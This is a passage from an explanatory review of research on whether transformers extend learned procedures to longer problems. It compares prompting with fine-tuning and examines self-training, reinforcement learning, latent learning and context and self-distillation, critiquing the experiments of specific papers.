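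The theory also requires the model to solve a problem recursively, with each step starting from the result of the last. In the experiments, the model therefore received only the current rows at each step, not all the earlier steps as in an ordinary scratchpad, and a program fed its output back in as the next input. The model also combined all the symbols in a column into a single input, so it didn't have to learn which bit stood above which parity.

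### What training provably finds

Xiao and Liu leave open whether gradient descent finds a rule that extends. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that it does for a transformer with one layer and no information about position, on the LEGO task. Each LEGO problem is a chain of statements such as b = −a, and the model has to work out the value of each variable in turn.

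How far the model extends beyond the problem lengths it trained on depends on how actions change the state. With the coin, exactly one action takes heads to tails, and exactly one leaves heads as it is. Mathematicians call such a set of actions "simply transitive". With such actions, a model trained on problems of a fixed short length can solve problems of length dᶜ, where d is the greatest length the setup allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

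Now suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and each action rearranges all the cups. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move the ball from the first place to the third. For such tasks, the paper proves only that the model extends to a fixed multiple of the training length. Because many actions have the same effect on a given state, irrelevant statements keep more of the model's attention.

The coin therefore falls in the theorem's favourable case, so LaMDA's failure looks less like a limit on what training can do. But every LEGO statement includes the name of the variable it depends on, which the model can use to find the next statement, while a bare string of bits has no such names.

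### Less text to search

If old text is the problem, the model can also write a summary and discard the rest. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with Codex in 2022 by deleting everything except its last complete addition step. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) studies models that do this throughout. These models write a segment of working, end it with a summary, and start the next segment with only that summary in context.

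With an ordinary trace, a transformer large enough for the job provably has a depth and width that grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. With summaries, they grow with the logarithm of the memory the algorithm uses, which can be far smaller than the number of steps. A search may take millions of steps but needs to remember only its current position and the choices that led there.

These proofs concern what a transformer can represent, so the researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably. Models of the same size that wrote ordinary traces failed once the text passed a certain length, although larger ones got further.

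Looped transformers do without written steps. They run the same layers repeatedly, so a longer problem can get more processing. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined two kinds trained only on final answers to problems of up to 12 tokens. On problems of 15 tokens, one kind still computed every intermediate state correctly. Both kinds became unreliable on much longer problems because their internal states degraded and they rarely corrected mistakes.

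### Training on the model's own answers

A model that is accurate slightly beyond its training length can produce its own longer examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-million-parameter transformer on two million correct additions of up to 16 digits. They wrote the numbers backwards, so that 128 + 367 = 495 became 821 + 763 = 594. The model could then start with the ones column and deal with each carry as it arose.

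The model next solved 50,000 additions of 17-digit numbers, and the researchers trained it on its answers along with the original data. They repeated this with 18 digits, then 19, and so on. Nobody checked the answers, yet the model learned to add numbers of up to 100 digits nearly perfectly. The same method took a model that started with copying strings of up to 10 digits and taught it to copy strings of more than 120.

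This works only while nearly all the new answers are right. If a model trains on too many mistakes, it makes more of them in the next round, and accuracy soon collapses. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Among the models they trained on up to 10 digits, those with less than 98% accuracy on 11 digits got worse as they trained on more of their own answers.

Harder tasks required filtering the answers. In ordinary addition, wrong answers were often too short, and removing short answers kept accuracy above 98% up to 70 digits. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. The models averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both the vote and the length filter, models that started with five-digit numbers reached nearly perfect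 accuracy at multiplying two nine-digit numbers.

Pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters extended faster than the small model. By contrast, pretraining had made little difference when Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA on a fixed set of short problems.

The theory of LEGO tasks also covers self-training. For actions like rearranging the cups, a model that trains on its own solutions of one length can then solve problems twice as long. If it starts at length 5, it reaches length 160 after five rounds.

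Self-training avoids the condition in Anil and colleagues' claim without refuting the claim. The correct solutions that the researchers supply are still all short, as in the 2022 work, but they also supply longer questions that gradually increase in difficulty. Such questions are easy to generate in arithmetic, but in fields such as mathematical proof, it may be hard to produce new questions or to tell which are slightly harder than the last ones.

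### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, and software rewards it if the final answer is right. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the steps, so the model can learn its own method.

Some evidence suggests that what a model learns in training extends to longer problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six. However, a puzzle counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. If all the six-number puzzles were equally hard, 40% would correspond to a success rate of only about 1.6% per attempt.

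Improvement on single problems carries over only partly to chains of problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 36.6 percentage points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but by only 9.1 points when each test item combined two problems. If success on each problem were independent of the other, the gain on pairs would have been at least 13 points, whatever the starting score. *h1* (2025) joins short problems into chains and trains on gradually longer ones. It reports better results on longer chains and on much harder tasks, but its method also trains the model on longer problems.

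Rewarding only the answer gives little guidance when a solution has many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake about once in a million attempts. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified transformer. Reinforcement learning teaches it to combine steps up to a critical number, beyond which the reward gives almost no signal, while supervised training on the steps can go further. The coin adds another problem, because a guess earns the reward half the time however bad the working is.

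Training also limits how much the model may write. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) points out that only attempts that finish within this limit earn a reward, so the model learns to stop near it. If the model continues past the limit at test time, it has to work with longer texts than any it saw in training. Anil and colleagues had suspected a similar problem with the end markers in their parity data.

### What the prompt did without

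These methods show that training on short problems can produce a procedure that works on longer ones. But they all need something that LaMDA's four worked examples did not:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Index hints | A label on every bit, and training lengths fairly close to the test length |
| Turing Programs | Very long traces and a special form of attention |
| Rows and markers | A layout designed for each task, and a program that feeds each step back in |
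| Summaries | A procedure whose current state fits in a short text, and software that removes the rest |
| Self-training | Longer questions in order of difficulty, and often a filter for wrong answers |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to check answers, and a model that already succeeds sometimes |

The first four also depend on a known algorithm. A prompt with worked examples does too, but a person can write four solutions by hand. Hundreds of thousands of correct traces have to come from a program that already carries out the procedure, and that program could usually supply long examples too.

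The prompt worked only with a very large pretrained model, and Codex needed a carefully designed format for long addition. The redesigned traces help a small model with no pretraining in a similar way. Their labels, markers and neighbouring columns show the model where to attend, the part of the procedure that LaMDA failed to learn from plain traces.

### Steps that make results worse

Correct steps don't always help a model with longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each statement comes with a proof that it is true or false, written in the proof-checking language Lean. They fine-tuned pretrained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models either to write the proof and then the verdict, or to give the verdict directly. The training statements had proofs of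 up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

The researchers describe a set of statements by its depth, meaning the number of steps in a proof, and its breadth, meaning the number of different statements of a given size. They compared four sets:

| Statements | Shape | Better method on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | Broadest | Proof first |
| Only "if ... then" | Broad | Proof first |
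| Whether a given statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrowest | Direct verdict |
| Whether pigeons can each have their own hole, when each may use only some of the holes | Deepest, fairly narrow | Direct verdict |

On the pigeonhole problems, a 7-billion-parameter model did up to 50 percentage points worse when it wrote a proof first. This is surprising because written steps should help most on problems that take many steps.

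Tong and colleagues found that the models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on deep problems they often kept writing without reaching a verdict. Part of the gap therefore comes from models failing to stop, which also caused many of the errors that Meta-RFFT reduced.

The "or" problems suggest another reason. A transformer can use attention to search a whole list at once for a statement. Writing a proof replaces that search with a long series of steps, any of which can go wrong. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had seen the same effect when models looked for the most frequent symbol in a string. Models without a scratchpad extended well to longer strings, but those with a scratchpad that required sorting the symbols learned more slowly and did worse on longer strings.

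The proofs Tong and colleagues used came from a standard search procedure, included its dead ends, and were not designed to be easy for a transformer to continue. The researchers did not test labels, markers or summaries. Their results show that correct steps are not enough, but leave open whether a better format would have helped. The pigeonhole problems would have been hard even with a better format, because their proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

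## The same data given in the prompt and in training

Part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on the coin problems could come from the data, since the two methods used different examples. Later researchers gave models the same or similar examples in the prompt and in fine-tuning, mostly without written steps. Prompting did better at picking up hidden patterns and reversing facts, but fine-tuning did better at learning artificial grammars. These experiments hardly test longer problems, but they show whether putting information in the prompt has a general advantage. The coin result might be one example of that advantage.

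### What makes a comparison fair

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, blame the conflicting results on inconsistent experiments. They set three conditions for a fair comparison:

| Condition | The problem it avoids | How they meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A precisely defined task that the model has never seen | The model may know a public test from pretraining, or misread the instructions | Invented languages, with no instructions |
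| The same data, with each method at its best | One method may lose because of poor settings | The same examples for both, with the best number of training passes or of repetitions in the prompt |
| A score that means the same for both methods | The prompt itself can change the score | A test of whether the model prefers valid strings to nearly valid ones |

The third condition concerns loss, a common measure of how improbable a text is under a model. A fine-tuned model processes a test string on its own, while a prompted model processes it after a long list of examples. A difference in loss may therefore come from the text before the string rather than from what the model has learned. Loss can also fall for both valid and invalid strings.

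Accuracy is less of a problem, because the percentages are comparable if both methods answer the same question and a program checks the answers. The coin experiment therefore did reasonably well on the third condition. It failed the second condition because the two methods had different data, and the first because any large model's training data includes text about coins.

Equal data also doesn't mean equal cost. Fine-tuning is expensive once, during training, while a long prompt adds to the cost of every answer.

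### Hidden patterns

Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, wrote four kinds of problem that look laborious but have an easy way out. One of their sums is

(1 + 6) + (−3 + 3) × (−1 − 3 + 9 − 5)

The middle bracket is zero, so the last one doesn't matter and the answer is 7. Every sum in the set has a shortcut like this. In the code task, a program defines a long calculation but never uses the result. In the Boolean task, one part of a logical expression determines the value of the whole expression. In the relation task, the model has to determine from a list of connections between cities whether A and Z are connected, and a short route is usually enough to answer.

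They compared seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning used 1,600 examples, and the prompts contained up to 32. These are the results for two of the larger models:

| Task | Yi-6B, no examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Qwen1.5-7B, no examples | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 12.5% | 88.2% | 48.2% | 78.0% | 89.3% | 67.9% |
| Code | 51.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 57.6% | 72.0% | 86.8% |
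| Relation | 48.0% | 52.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 78.8% | 98.0% |
| Boolean | 55.7% | 64.1% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |

Prompting won 24 of the 28 comparisons across all models and tasks. Fine-tuning won the other four, all in arithmetic, by 21 to 40 percentage points. These margins are large, and the largest was for Yi-6B, although the paper describes them as slight advantages found only in Qwen models.

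The abstract also exaggerates the difference in data. It says that fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples than prompting, but fine-tuning used 1,600 examples and the prompt had 32, a ratio of 50. Even with a single example in the prompt, the ratio would be only 1,600.

The more serious problem is that the models got so little training. They went through the 1,600 examples once, in batches of eight, for a total of 200 updates. Ghosh and colleagues cite this single pass as a reason to distrust the result. In their own experiments, the best number of passes had a median of 7.5 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models, though on smaller training sets. Yin and colleagues anticipate the objection by reporting that the average accuracy of one model stopped improving after about 100 updates. But they also lowered the learning rate steadily after the first 20 updates, so later updates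 changed the weights less and less. The plateau therefore doesn't show that a longer run or a different learning rate would have failed.

Fine-tuning seems to have gone wrong in some cases. Fine-tuning on Boolean problems cut Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on new Boolean problems from 71.9% to 41.7%. On the relation task, which has only two possible answers, three of the small models scored about 20% without examples, presumably because they often wrote something other than "True" or "False". One of them, Qwen1.5-1.8B, still scored only 21.3% after fine-tuning. A few examples in the prompt show the model the required answer format, which may explain part of prompting's advantage.

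The patterns are also shortcuts, so a model can score well by finding one even if it fails on sums in general. Yin and colleagues checked for this by testing the models on problems without the pattern, and report that prompted models held up better.

The closest they came to testing longer problems was a set of sums with up to four terms instead of three and numbers up to 20 instead of 10. On these, the fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B fell from 89.9% to 32.1%, and the prompted model fell from 63.4% to 34.5%. The prompted model lost less only because it had started lower, and the two finished with similar scores.

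Yin and colleagues conclude that prompting works better because examples in the prompt make the model switch to a different method. They disturbed the attention heads of a small model, GPT-Neo, one at a time to see which mattered most for the arithmetic task. Fine-tuning put one new head among the six most important, while examples in the prompt put in five, and examples without a hidden pattern put in two. Their explanation is plausible for GPT-Neo, which did 9 points better with prompting than with fine-tuning, but they didn't look inside the models that found the same pattern more reliably through fine-tuning.

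### Facts in reverse

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" often can't name the film's director. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Lampinen and Chaudhry tested it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 3,600 examples about invented celebrities. In the examples about some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the model the description and four names to choose from.

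With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25%. The training set also contained celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a strong bias toward those names as well as missing knowledge.

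Prompting beat fine-tuning by a smaller margin on invented comparisons. The model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The prompted model's accuracy also dropped on the celebrity test when Lampinen and Chaudhry replaced the names with nonsense words, so its earlier success had depended partly on the names being ordinary.

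Another, larger dataset consisted of real facts about 110 kinds of animal and object, with the nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by nonsense words. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on reversals and two-step deductions, even though the prompt held only about an eighth of the documents. But this time fine-tuning alone beat guessing on reversals. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can also use the second fact to connect eagles with birds.

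In the hardest test, the model had only one fact about a category, which larger category it belonged to, and had to work out everything that followed from it. Prompting barely helped. With a smaller version of Gemini, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including the deductions.

Reversal failures may also have a narrow cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes them to training language models to predict text from left to right. Its models had learned inverse relations, and training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in both directions. If that is right, reversal failures are weak evidence about learning a procedure such as addition, where the model uses the steps in the order it learned them.

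Written reasoning closes part of the gap. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) repeated the celebrity test and let the fine-tuned model think before answering. Thinking helped noticeably, while several attempts without thinking didn't help, and having the facts in the prompt still worked best. A model that thinks can check a candidate by recalling that person's description, which is the direction it trained on, but it first has to come up with the right name.

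### Derivatoids

One of Lampinen and Chaudhry's experiments concerns a skill instead of facts. They invented an operation called the derivatoid, which looks like differentiation in calculus but follows different rules:

| Expression | Its derivatoid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| bˣ | xᵇ | 35ˣ becomes x³⁵ |
| c·xᵉ | (c + e)·xᵉ⁺² | 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶ |
| Logarithm of x | Logarithm of the logarithm of x | log₃₉(x) becomes log₃₉(log₃₉(x)) |
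| sin, cos, tan | meep, morp, moop | sin(x) becomes meep(x) |
| u × v | v × u + du × dv | See below |

In the last row, du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v. To transform 35ˣ × sin(x), the model swaps the two factors, finds the derivatoid of each, multiplies these and adds the result:

sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x)

There are also rules for sums and for one function inside another, but all the reported results are for products.

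The design meets much of what Ghosh and colleagues ask for. The operation is new, so the model can't have learned it in pretraining, but the symbols are mostly familiar. The prompt contains k solved expressions, and fine-tuning goes through the same number several times. Lampinen and Chaudhry used a separate set of problems to choose the learning rate and the stopping point. The test used combinations missing from the examples. For instance, a model might see exponentials times polynomials and logarithms times sines, and then have to transform an exponential times a logarithm.

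Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning when k was small. Its score hardly changed as k grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Both methods did about as well on the missing combinations as on new expressions of the kinds they had seen.

Prompting needed fewer examples than fine-tuning here, but it didn't generalize any further, because neither method had trouble with the unfamiliar combinations. On the coin problems, by contrast, fine-tuning did better at familiar lengths and worse at long ones. However, the derivatoid test doesn't include longer expressions. Every question has two factors, and a fair equivalent of a 20-step coin problem would have many more.

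The score also makes it hard to tell how much of the task a model has learned. ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer in the right order, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. The first half of every correct answer is the question with its factors swapped. A model could learn this from a couple of examples and earn a good part of the score without working out the other rules. That might be why the prompted model's score stayed flat, but the paper doesn't report how many answers were entirely correct.

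A few examples can also fit more than one rule. If 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶, the 7 could be 3 + 4, as intended, or 2 × 3 + 1.

Lampinen and Chaudhry also tried adding a sentence before each answer in the fine-tuning data that named the two kinds of expression, such as an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. This helped with eight examples and helped less with four. Placing the sentence after the answer removed the benefit, as it had for LaMDA on coin problems. General remarks about mathematics before the answer didn't help either, so the benefit depended on the sentence's content, not just its mathematical tone.

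They describe the derivatoid results as preliminary. Only the fine-tuning data included the written step, so the prompted model lacked the kind of help that had made the difference for LaMDA. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) shows how much written steps can matter when small transformers learn versions of parity from examples in their context. Without the steps, the transformers struggled as the number of versions grew, even on versions and string lengths they had trained on.

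### Fifty examples in the prompt, in the weights or in both

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with exact scoring in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*. They invented words such as "brindlex" for facts and rules, and gave four small models 50 examples of each task. They put the examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the models on them briefly, or did both.

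All four models recalled every fact from the prompt, but no more than 5% of the facts after 20 updates to their weights. The three Qwen3 models also applied a simple invented rule for changing one number into another perfectly from the prompt, and much less well after fine-tuning. But Llama-3.2-1B scored only 15% on the rule from the prompt and 69% after fine-tuning.

The hardest task had two steps. The model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them, depending on the outcome. These are the scores with 20 updates:

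| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.7% | 39.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 32.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.3% | 3.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.0% | 45.7% | 93.7% |

The combination resembles few-shot fine-tuning, which had also been the best method on coin problems. Niu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the smallest Qwen model. Units associated with the comparison were more active when the examples were in the prompt, and units associated with the arithmetic were more active after fine-tuning. When the fine-tuned model also had the examples in its prompt, the two groups were active together. They didn't switch any of the units off, so this is a correlation.

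The fine-tuning scores are probably too low. Niu and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout, and the smallest Qwen model recalled under 5% of the facts even after 200 updates. Other settings might have worked better. A fair ranking would need each method at its best, so the table is better evidence for combining the methods than for ranking them.

### Learning a grammar

Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages to meet the conditions they had set. In one language, the smallest blocks are short runs of digits. One block is either 3 1 or 1 2 3, another is 6 5 or 6 4 5, and a third is 8 7 or 9 8 7. Further rules arrange blocks into groups and groups into larger groups, with a random choice between two options each time. A finished string has between 30 and 72 digits.

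The model sees only valid strings, either in training or in the prompt. The test uses new valid strings and invalid ones made from them by adding, removing or replacing a single digit. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen valid string than to a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always ranks the valid string higher scores 1.

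The comparison covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough strings (for example, 512), every model scored above 0.99. Scores from prompting varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples, the average was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families but 0.59 for Llama-3. At equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning did better in most models, and its lead grew with more data. Only a few models, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, did nearly as well with prompting.

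Adding examples to a prompt eventually stops helping, while fine-tuning can keep using more data. Ghosh and colleagues put up to 1,536 strings, about 77,000 tokens, in a prompt. Models that had room for more examples still stopped improving before that point, and some got worse towards the end.

The prompted model also did much worse when the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining, while fine-tuning was largely unaffected. This agrees with the drop that Lampinen and Chaudhry saw with nonsense names, and with the failure of few-shot fine-tuning when Anil and colleagues put the coin problems in an unfamiliar style. A prompted model has to rely on what it already associates with the symbols, while fine-tuning can change those associations.

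To test the model outside the distribution, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar, for instance turning 1 2 3 into 1 3 2, and measured how well it recognized valid strings of the changed language. The two methods performed equally, and both did well only when one rule had changed.

This is weak evidence about length generalization. A long coin problem differs from a short one only in the number of steps, whereas the changed languages follow a new rule that none of the examples show. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have good reason to reject 1 3 2. The grammar can't be used for a proper length test either, because it never produces a string of more than 72 digits.

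The tie also didn't hold for ordinary language. On MNLI, a public set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better than examples in the prompt on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models' pretraining data included MNLI, and they note that its kinds of text may not differ enough to count as separate distributions.

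### What training leaves unused

Prompting worked better on reversed facts, and fine-tuning worked better on grammars. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why. The term comes from experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, which showed that they had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for them.

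Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a model's weights mostly fails to do this. Training stores information in a form that suits the task at hand, and a different task may not be able to reach it. Information in the prompt stays available in full, and the model can use it for whatever the question requires. Suppose a model has trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and on questions in the same direction. The account predicts four outcomes:

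| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Wrong |

The model can recall the fact (top row) and can reverse a fact (lower left cell). It fails only when it has to reverse a fact stored in its weights.

Their clearest experiment uses 4,096 secret codes, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. They trained a transformer from random weights on the full definition of every code and on messages written in it. For some codes, the messages never used certain symbols. After training, the model could recite the definitions, including the entries for the unused symbols, and could encode messages containing those symbols if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, its accuracy on those messages was close to zero.

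The researchers then trained a second model with relevant training documents, and some irrelevant ones, in its context. This model could use the neglected symbols, and a similar one could reverse facts. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help. The researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a system could find them, which is the hard part of building one.

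Even with the right document in its context, the model also needed training texts that stated information and then used it. Without such texts, accuracy was about 6% on the codes and 12% on the reversals.

Lampinen and colleagues found that models can sometimes generalize from what they learned in training. Their models could reverse facts without help when related facts pointed to the answer, as eagles' wings had done for Gemini. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in what models remember. Models recall facts more easily when the question resembles the conditions of training.

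This explains several of the results. The grammar test uses the same skill as training, judging how probable a string is, so fine-tuning should do well. The derivatoid test applies the same operation as training to new combinations, and the prompt had no special advantage there. Reversed facts require information in a form that training never used. The hidden patterns fit this explanation less well, because fine-tuning used the same task as the test and still usually did worse than the prompt. The short training run may be the reason.

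### Whether longer problems are latent

Lampinen and colleagues did not test longer problems, but their account predicts that a model trained on 20 flips will succeed on 40. The model doesn't need to recall a stored fact, because the two tokens it needs for each step of a 40-bit string are in the prompt, and it has practised combining them thousands of times. This matches the case in the Plato table where the sentence is in the prompt and the account predicts success. LaMDA had trouble finding those tokens among the others, which latent learning assumes the model can do.

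The account better explains the results of fine-tuning with quoted rules. When those models wrote out a rule that was not in the input, they put information stored in their weights into their context, where they could use it more flexibly. The models in the code experiment had no chance to do this. They could recite a definition, so they might have been able to encode the neglected symbols if they had written it down first.

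Training with relevant documents in the context also resembles few-shot fine-tuning, which Anil and colleagues suspected works only if the model can already do the task from a prompt. The low scores of 6% and 12% support the related idea that examples in the context help only a model that has learned to use them. The scores don't explain why the same model could use examples for coins but not for programs.

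Cai and colleagues found that the ability to handle longer problems can also transfer from one task to another through a model's weights. Their transformers often extended addition to longer numbers without any long addition in training or a worked example in the prompt. But the effect was unreliable, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

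## Training a model on what it can do with examples in view

If a model can solve a problem with worked examples in its prompt, a developer can train it to give the same response without them. Several groups have moved skills, instructions and facts from the prompt into the weights this way. When this succeeds where ordinary fine-tuning did worse, it suggests that the weights can hold the skill, so the problem is the usual training data or how the model trains on it. No one appears to have published a test of whether a skill moved into the weights this way still extends to longer problems, as LaMDA's skill at the coin task did when it was prompted.

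### Context distillation

Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in their prompts. The teacher gets a question along with instructions, worked examples or room for a scratchpad, while the student gets little more than the question. Training then makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answer. The developer needs to supply questions but not correct answers.

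Their best test of worked examples was a task in which a 6.7-billion-parameter model turned English questions into database queries:

| Version of the model | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| With the examples in its prompt | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Without them | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Without them, after context distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Without them, after ordinary fine-tuning on the examples | 13.4% | 18.9% |

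With eight examples, the student kept nearly all of the teacher's accuracy. It also trained on many more questions and answers than the ordinary fine-tuned model, which trained only on the four or eight examples. The model itself generated the extra questions and answers.

Snell and colleagues also trained a model to add without writing out its steps in a scratchpad. They first fine-tuned T5-small, a small Google model, on 500 additions with written steps, which brought it to 93% accuracy. They then trained a copy to give the same answers directly, which raised its accuracy without written steps from 0% to about 95%. Fine-tuning on scratchpads and then on answers reached only 72%.

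This result has little bearing on the claim about prompts, because the teacher had learned addition through fine-tuning. An 11-billion-parameter model couldn't do scratchpad addition from a prompt either, so the researchers fine-tuned that one too, and its student reached only 17%. All the additions in training and in the test had one to eight digits. A student that answers directly would also be poorly suited to longer problems, since it has to do the whole sum in a fixed number of layers. To keep LaMDA's coin skill, a student would have to work without the examples but still write out the steps.

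*Efficient LLM Context Distillation* (2024) tested students on unfamiliar data, though not on longer problems. Its teachers had 16 examples in their prompts, and the tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another. On data from a different source, the students were about as accurate as the teachers were on familiar data.

### The student's own text

A student that trains on its teacher's text has a weakness at test time. It then has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, and the training text contains few of those. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, addressed this with self-distillation fine-tuning, which they released in January 2026. Their training set pairs each question with a demonstration, which is a good response to that same question. Each round of training has four steps:

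1. The student gets only the question and writes a response.
2. The teacher gets the question, the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way, including its thinking. It writes nothing. Instead, it goes through the student's response and computes the probability of every possible next token at each point.
3. Software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
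4. The teacher's weights move between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's.

The last step is a compromise, because a fixed teacher gave worse results and a teacher that always had the student's latest weights made training unstable.

Training minimizes

L(θ) = D(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)) = E[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π(y|x, c) ) ]

Here x is the question, c is the demonstration, y is a response and θ stands for the student's weights. The student gives the response the probability π_θ(y|x), and the teacher, which also has the demonstration in its prompt, gives it the probability π(y|x, c). E is the average over responses that the student generates. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

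Suppose the student is writing out a coin problem and has reached a line that should end with "tails". It gives "tails" a probability of 60% and "heads" 40%, while the teacher gives 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence at this token is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

If training raises the student's probability for "tails" to 80%, the divergence falls to 0.04. The same calculation applies at every token of the response. Shenfeld and colleagues report that swapping the two distributions worked best in practice, although the algorithm in their appendix uses the original order.

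If the student wrote a wrong state three lines earlier, the teacher computes its probabilities from the text with that error included, so the student practices continuing after its own mistake. This could matter for long problems, since Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in the text lower a model's accuracy on later steps.

### Gains and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They also measured forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training. On six general tests, the model averaged 65.5% before training.

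| New task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | General tests after ordinary fine-tuning | General tests after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

The two methods differ more in how much the model forgets than in how much it learns. Ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry lowered the model's score for following instructions from 74.3% to 35.3%, while self-distillation lowered it to 66.8%. When one model learned the three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost much of each skill as soon as training on the next task began.

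The method also did well with facts, which Lampinen and colleagues had found hard for models to use flexibly once they were in the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues had another model write questions and answers from articles about natural disasters in 2025, and trained a model on these. They then asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. Training directly on the articles scored 7%, ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and answers 80%, self-distillation 98%, and a model with the right article in its prompt 100%.

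The benefit of self-distillation depends on how well the model uses its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but about 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. It also takes about two and a half times as much computation and four times as long.

These results mainly show that a model can learn more from an ordinary training set, with a demonstration for every question, if the demonstrations serve as context and not as text to copy. They don't show that a skill learned from four examples can be trained into the weights. LaMDA's examples solved other problems, but each demonstration here answers the same question the teacher is given, so it is unsurprising that the right demonstration raised the teacher's success at choosing tools from 42% to 100%.

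*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method closer to the coin case. The teacher uses the same context, such as a set of instructions, for many questions, and the student again trains on its own responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found it difficult to train a model that doesn't reason at length to write out its reasoning. This could make it harder to teach a procedure whose steps the student doesn't already tend to write.

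### When the teacher knows too much

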